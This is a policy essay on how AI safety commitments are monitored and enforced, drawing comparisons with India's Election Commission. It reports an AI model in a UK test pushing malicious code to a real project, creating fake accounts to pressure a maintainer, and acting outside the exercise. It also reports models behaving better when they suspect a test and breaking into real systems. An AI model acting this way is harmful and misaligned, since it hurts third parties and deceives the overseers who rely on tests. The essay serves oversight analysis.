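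Suppose a company would gain $100 million by releasing a model before finishing the tests it had promised. Even a certain fine of $3 million would not stop it. If the company's annual turnover were $20 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million. At the 80 percent chance of detection used in the earlier examples, the company would finish the tests first if it thought a detected breach had more than about a 21 percent chance of drawing the maximum fine. This calculation ignores delay and public reaction.

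The Commission does not seem to have fined any developer of a general-purpose model so far. Four months is too short to conclude much from that, but companies have no past cases from which to judge how likely a fine is.

### The bills before Congress

Congress has not yet given any federal body the power to block a model. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

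Anthropic's leaked draft would let the Commerce Department block a model only if it persuaded a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe. The harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage or involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and result from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the draft would require the judge to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft does not mention the harm from leaving the model available. It would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so some critics thought it would make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now. But Hashim found some of its provisions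 better than FRONTIER's, including those on company security.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft bill reflected ideas the company had advocated for months and left out some things the company wanted (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). There is also a decent argument for involving a court, because an administration that has already cut off a company over a policy disagreement might misuse the power to block that company's models. However, involving a court would cause delay, which matters a great deal if the danger is imminent.

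By 4 December the proposals had become much tougher. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a revised FRONTIER Act, a draft SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. MONITOR would require approval before each release of an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

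Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Meanwhile, the White House is acting without a statute of this kind. Its task force on advanced AI has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The September accord had already called for outside evaluators.

### The request to pause cryptography research

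In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. The companies had found weaknesses and reported them to the government. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) adds that the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with the NSA. According to Hashim and colleagues, the agency also urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards.

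On 5 December the companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

Nothing public suggests that the NSA's request had legal force, so it is comparable to the Election Commission's 1996 fax to Punjab, which the state government obeyed. The AI companies took some precautions in the area that worried the agency, but they left it unclear whether they had done what it asked. They may have quietly paused the work, cut it back, or carried on.

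The companies had reason to be careful even without a request, since they and their customers rely on the same cryptography as everyone else. They also had reason to keep the government happy, because it buys AI products and already has an informal say over releases. The restrictions they announced are therefore weak evidence that the request changed anything.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest in judging this research. It protects American communications but also spies on foreign ones, and a weakness nobody else knows about could help it spy. Nobody has shown that this was its motive. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because discoveries will not stay within one country or a few companies (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). A pause by two companies would do little to stop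 a third that was close to the same result.

### Boards and outside evaluators

A company's board has the best access and the most direct power, since it can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board used this power in November 2023, when it removed Sam Altman for not being consistently candid with it. Almost all the employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors responsible lost their seats. The board had the legal right to remove him, but it could not run the company without its staff, whose jobs and shares were also at risk. Directors at other AI companies know this, which may make them less willing to dismiss a chief executive.

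Outside evaluators have less to lose inside the company than its staff do, but they depend on it for access and sometimes for money. Under Anthropic's draft, a company could pay its evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, but it could still hire a more lenient evaluator next time. Evaluators would not need a licence, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available".

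Even an honest verdict may not bind the company. Zhang reports that at a New York City Council hearing in October, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would not promise to automatically withhold a model that had not passed independent safety tests.

METR is less exposed to commercial pressure. It is a nonprofit funded by donations, and it said in 2025 that it had taken no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they had given it free access to models. It needs that access, but it still disagreed publicly with Anthropic in its 2026 review.

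The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so taxpayers fund it and no company can cut its budget. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) shows that it will publish findings that embarrass both a company and itself. During a test in which the institute had left internet access on, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

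But no UK law obliges companies to give the institute their models before release, and ministers can change what it studies. In 2025 they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and narrowed its work to security. The equivalent American centre is in an even weaker position. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a House committee was still advancing a bill to put the centre into law.

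| Judge | Who pays | Access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | The company | Full, in principle | Usually keeps its findings private |
| Hired evaluator | The company | What the contract allows | What the contract allows |
| METR | Donors | What each company agrees to | Publishes its own conclusions; the company may remove confidential details |
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | What each company agrees to | Publishes critical findings; answers to ministers |

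The companies and their evaluators also recruit from the same small group of people. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, argues that California needs stronger evaluators. According to its notes, one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives SB 53's incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but an evaluator who hopes to work for a company next year has a reason to judge it leniently, much as an election commissioner may hope for another government post.

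### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also rely on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an OpenAI investigation concluded that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

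The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both sides could be partly right. A company that gives an outsider access to its secrets needs rules about who shares what, and an employee can break those rules with good intentions. A company can also enforce such rules most strictly against people whose disclosures it dislikes. No independent party has published a finding on which happened here. Either way, other employees will probably be more cautious with METR, so METR will learn less.

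SB 53 gives such employees limited help. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for the law's whistleblower protections. The protections cover reports to public authorities and certain colleagues, but not reports to a private evaluator. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) describes a secure portal where the state's attorney general has invited AI workers to report unsafe practices, anonymously if they wish. Using the portal is safer for the worker, but it doesn't help METR.

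### Where the comparison with India fails

India's Election Commission has a constitutional duty to run elections, and no party can take power without one. If the Commission bans a politician from campaigning in Uttar Pradesh, the politician can't choose a more lenient regulator for that election. No AI regulator has comparable power over companies, because the chips, electricity, staff and customers a developer needs come from many suppliers and countries, and no single body controls them all.

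The release of a model is the closest equivalent AI companies have to an election. A licensing law such as MONITOR would give one American regulator control over releases, which matter to every company selling in the United States. If the law covered only release, a company could still use a dangerous model internally, perhaps to build the next one.

India's Election Commission also has power over the civil servants who carry out a minister's decisions, whereas the engineers who carry out an AI company's decisions work for the company, which can fire them if they refuse.

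### What the earlier cases suggest for AI

An enforcer needs a penalty it is willing to use. India's Commission has apparently never withdrawn a party's recognition over a breach of the Code, but within a day in April 2019 it barred four politicians from campaigning. American AI law has small fines, and the bills would add the power to block a model altogether. An intermediate penalty would help, such as suspending one risky feature until the company runs a test it skipped. The Commission's 2014 campaign ban on Amit Shah was similar.

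The regulator should also be able to act before a court rules. South Africa's Electoral Court fined Visvin Reddy five weeks after the vote, when he was already in parliament. Anthropic's draft would cause a similar delay by requiring the Commerce Department to win its case first. A regulator could order a halt of, say, 14 days, which would end unless a judge extended it. That time limit would also reduce the damage a vindictive administration could do.

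Someone other than the AI company should choose its auditor. India's government holds two of the three votes on the committee that appoints election commissioners, and a company that picks and pays its own auditor has even more control over who judges it. A regulator could assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a fund to which every large developer contributes, so that auditors would not lose clients by writing harsh reports.

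Evaluators should be free to publish their disagreements. In 2019 the Commission kept Ashok Lavasa's dissents in its files, so outsiders could not judge whether it had been right to clear the prime minister. Every evaluator's contract should include at least the right METR has to say when a company has removed something.

Equal treatment also matters, especially when the White House both buys from AI companies and polices them. An AI company that the government favours could gain from officials applying rules mainly to its competitors, like the ruling party in the earlier example of a biased enforcer. An AI regulator could avoid the doubts that followed the Commission's transfers in West Bengal by publishing its reasons whenever it holds back or clears a model.

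Outsiders also need a way to make a reluctant enforcer decide. The Commission imposed the 2019 bans on the day the Supreme Court heard a private citizen's petition. Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue for the penalties, and nobody can force the office to explain why it hasn't sued. The legislature could let citizens ask a court to set a deadline for that explanation, while leaving the decision to sue to the attorney general.

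## How breaches of AI commitments become visible, and when the duties begin

Somebody has to notice that a company may have broken its promise before anyone can ask a court to make a regulator act faster. Indian ministers who breach the election code by laying a foundation stone are easy to notice because they usually want a crowd and photographers there, but an AI company can skip a promised test without anyone outside the company knowing.

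### What outsiders can see

| What the company does | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|
| Releases a model | The release itself, on the day |
| Publishes a safety report | Its date and contents, but rarely the data behind it |
| Has a safety incident | Whatever the company, a tester or a victim discloses |
| Uses a model internally | Very little, unless the company or its staff describe it |
| Protects its model weights | Almost nothing until somebody steals them |
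| Skips a test | Nothing, unless it had promised to report on that test |

A missing or late safety report is the easiest breach to spot. Other breaches, like the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters, may stay hidden until the company reports them.

Outside graders try to make companies easier to compare. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and moved xAI from fourth place to seventh. Grading companies by name avoids one weakness of Responsible Care, whose members all looked alike to the public. But graders and companies can disagree about what counts as safe. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, even though their customers can add their own safety controls.

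### Who has a reason to complain

Indian parties watch each other closely and often complain to the Commission. AI companies don't seem to do the same, though they have a motive, since a company that runs every promised test may lose customers to one that skips some and releases sooner. But companies can't observe a rival's internal testing the way a party can film a rally, and some may be reluctant to complain because they have skipped tests themselves.

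Employees know much more. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years doing research there and at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports Coxon's complaint that the two companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. By then the policy no longer committed the company to pause.

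Other employees complain anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, some of whom feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Anonymity protects these people but makes their claims hard to check. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October dispute the company's reasons, and uncertainty about which side is right may deter other employees from taking the same risk.

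Anthropic's staff can raise concerns internally, including through an emergency alert system and a general forum. These channels may get an honest mistake fixed quickly, but they are less useful to someone whose complaint is about the company's leaders. An employee who owns shares also has a financial reason to keep bad news inside the company.

Users can report faults to Anthropic by email, and the company pays outsiders who find security flaws. Like voters using India's cVIGIL app, these people can report problems they come across, such as a failed filter, but not a test that was never run. The app sends complaints to a public official, while Anthropic's users complain to the company itself.

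### The UK testing incident

Sometimes an outside tester makes the disclosure. On 28 July 2026 the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) detected unusual data transfers out of its systems during a routine test. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, disclosed that some of the AI agents the institute was testing had acted against real people and organisations.

In one exercise, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the model's cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a real software project. The developer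 rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

It isn't clear that anyone broke a safety commitment. The Record quotes the institute admitting that its own "evaluation design choices" had partly enabled the incident. A company in the same position would have had an obvious reason to say less.

The detection also involved some luck, since a model that sent less data might have escaped notice. The institute searched about 40,000 old test transcripts, containing close to four million messages, for any similar behaviour it had missed, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports.

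OpenAI had disclosed a security incident on 21 July. On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In all, three organisations came forward within two weeks. One disclosure may make the next easier, because the second organisation to admit a problem attracts less attention, but nobody has shown that this happened here.

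The institute and Anthropic published separate analyses of the UK incident on 23 October. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. Readers could compare the two analyses, but they could not read Ashok Lavasa's dissents in India, which were unpublished.

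For its own three incidents, Anthropic agreed to let METR read transcripts from outside the period in question and interview employees, who could share confidential information. The agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides consented. Outsiders rarely get this much access, and METR got it only after Anthropic had reported the incidents and chosen to grant it.

### When a model suspects a test

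In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the UK exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

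Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model may behave well only when it detects signs of a test. This is one of the two explanations offered for the newer models' better behaviour.

A company could run every test it promised, report the results honestly, and still leave the public with a false impression if its model behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model misbehaves in 2 percent of tasks when it suspects a test and in 20 percent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 95 percent of test cases, testers will see it misbehave in about 3 percent of them. If it suspects a test in only 10 percent of ordinary tasks, it will misbehave in about 18 percent of those. In practice, a model may behave no differently when it suspects a test.

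A promise to test models therefore needs to come with promises to monitor them in use and to report incidents. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, treats all three as parts of oversight.

### The statement against Anthropic

The broadest recent attempt to shame an AI company came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declared that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They accused it of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself warns could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness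 as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), whose co-author Hendrycks runs the center.

Anthropic weakened its pledges, but it published its February 2026 revision with its reasons, so "quietly" is an unfair description of that change. The word better describes how it changed a footnote in May 2025.

Anthropic does not seem to have answered the statement directly. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei at the stock exchange the next day, claiming that an "obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start. He was asking the public to trust the company's character, but the dispute was about how it had handled its promises.

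The share sale raised more than $81 billion, a record, so the statement didn't scare off investors. One of the center's charges may explain why. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the center accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. Investors who saw it as an advantage might want more shares, much as some voters reward a politician for a breach they approve of.

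Blame may have more effect on the people Anthropic wants to hire. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is losing allies who helped to make it. Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. The statement may have contributed, but so may the difficulty of controlling those models. The pause does not address the signatories' main complaint, because a company can keep building self-improving AI without releasing it.

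The wide range of people who signed the statement attracted attention but made it less useful as a standard. Signatories included campaigners for a pause in AI development and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. They agreed that Anthropic was unsafe but did not say what it could do to satisfy them. By contrast, when India's Election Commission censured Salman Khurshid in 2012, it was clear which promise he had to stop repeating.

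### Four possible starting points

A company can break a duty only once the duty applies. An AI duty could begin when a model is released publicly, when the company first uses it internally, when it reaches a certain level of capability, or when training starts. In each case, a company could avoid the duty by acting before it begins, as Indian states did when they made cash payments just before an election was announced.

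| Starting point | Can outsiders see it? | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Yes | Keep the model internal or offer it only to selected customers |
| First internal use | No | Describe early use as testing |
| Capability threshold | Only through test results | Test late or give the model too little computing power |
| Start of training | Rarely | Split the training or improve an older model |

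Public release, like an election announcement, is the easiest starting point to verify. But Mills reports that people inside Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally. If duties began at release, they would never apply to models kept internal. Some people favour selling products for science, business and other fields while keeping the strongest models inside the companies, which would let a company earn money from a model without ever releasing it.

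Keeping a model internal may also be the responsible decision, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is being cautious or avoiding its duties. But unreleased models were behind the Hugging Face hack, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A release rule would also have to cover partial releases. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, and iTnews reports that Mythos 5 lacks the safety filters built into the widely available Fable 5.

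Starting the duties at first internal use would cover these cases, but a check on the first day isn't enough. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of its Mythos Preview model before staff could use it more widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying behaviour appeared only after this review, during monitored internal use. The institute argues for introducing models in stages, monitoring their use and renewing permission repeatedly.

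A capability threshold tracks the danger most closely, since a weak model needs fewer precautions than a strong one, but capability is hard to measure. UK AISI reports that its measurements changed when it let AI agents use more computing power during tests. Suppose strict duties begin when a model can complete half of a set of tasks. If it completes 45 percent with a small amount of computing power and 60 percent with a large amount, whoever sets the amount decides whether the duties apply.

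The start of training is the earliest of the four, and the company knows the date in advance. Officials could limit the duty to runs that use a lot of computing power. The EU's AI Act uses such a threshold and counts all the computation used in training, so a company can't avoid it by splitting the work into smaller runs. But a rule this early would also cover models that turn out to be harmless, and a model trained below the limit may still become dangerous when it is run with more computing power. Companies can still act at this stage. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the first phase of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

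Duties could instead begin in steps. Before a large training run, a company would notify a regulator privately and secure the model's weights. First internal use would require monitoring and a review by outside evaluators, and release would require a public report. A company that never released the model would still have to meet the earlier duties. The results of capability tests could trigger stricter safeguards at any stage.

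### Restraint without an end date

India's Code stops applying when the election ends. A minister who can't announce a road in April may be able to announce it in June, and the restrictions on rival parties end at the same time. AI commitments usually have no end date, so a company can't tell how much it will have to give up.

In the earlier invented example, an actor expected to lose 13.6 from a breach. If it loses 1 for each week of restraint, it will keep to an eight-week rule, under which it loses 8, but not to one it expects to last 14 weeks or more.

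The Code works better because each campaign ends but elections continue, so parties can punish cheating at the next election. If two parties knew that an election would be their last, neither could punish the other later for cheating in it. AI companies may face the reverse, because their restraint has no end date but the race could end if one company gains a lead that nobody can overcome.

The repeated game from earlier shows why this matters. There, restraint paid if δ, the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round, was at least 0.5. Now suppose that breaking the code alone has a probability w of producing a permanent lead, worth 10 in every later round instead of 2. Restraint then pays if

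6/(1 − δ) ≥ 10 + δ(2 + 8w)/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5/(1 − w). If w is 0.25, δ must be at least 0.67. If w is 0.5, δ would have to reach 1, so even a very patient company would break the code. A company only has to believe in the permanent lead for this to happen.

The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a related "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up AI development and so give companies another reason to loosen them.

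Companies would give up less with each promise if it had a fixed term. They could hold back a type of model for 90 days, for example, and then decide again. The danger might remain after that, so somebody would need the power to extend the term. Without that power, the deadline would mainly serve as a shared date for resuming the race.

### The antitrust suit

Companies that want to agree on such a term also have to consider competition law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

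Similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement, and the subscribers may lose. Even so, the suit gives companies a reason to avoid saying "we will slow down if you do", the kind of promise mutual restraint depends on. A promise to slow down regardless of what rivals do carries less legal risk, but Anthropic has dropped its own such promise.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one. A waiver would need to be narrow because companies could use a safety agreement to keep prices high or keep out new competitors.

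The suit has not stopped all cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI issued their joint statement on cryptography in December, but it announced no pause. A regulator could avoid much of the legal problem by ordering every company to hold back for the same period, because the companies would then be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. The regulator would still have no authority over developers abroad.

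### A dated list of models

An AI company could give its evaluators a list of its models, similar to the project lists that the Election Commission obtained in Karnataka. The list would show when each model began training, when staff first used it, and which promised tests the company had completed. The public could see a version without the details that might help a thief.

Such a list would also make complaints easier. An employee who had used a model for two months could report that it was missing from the list without proving that the model was dangerous or revealing how it worked. The evaluator could then ask the company for its computing records.

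The list would show that a test took place, but not whether it was any good. It also would not make customers or investors care about a missed test. Somebody would still have to insist that the company keep the list up to date, since an order alone did not produce India's public register of violations.
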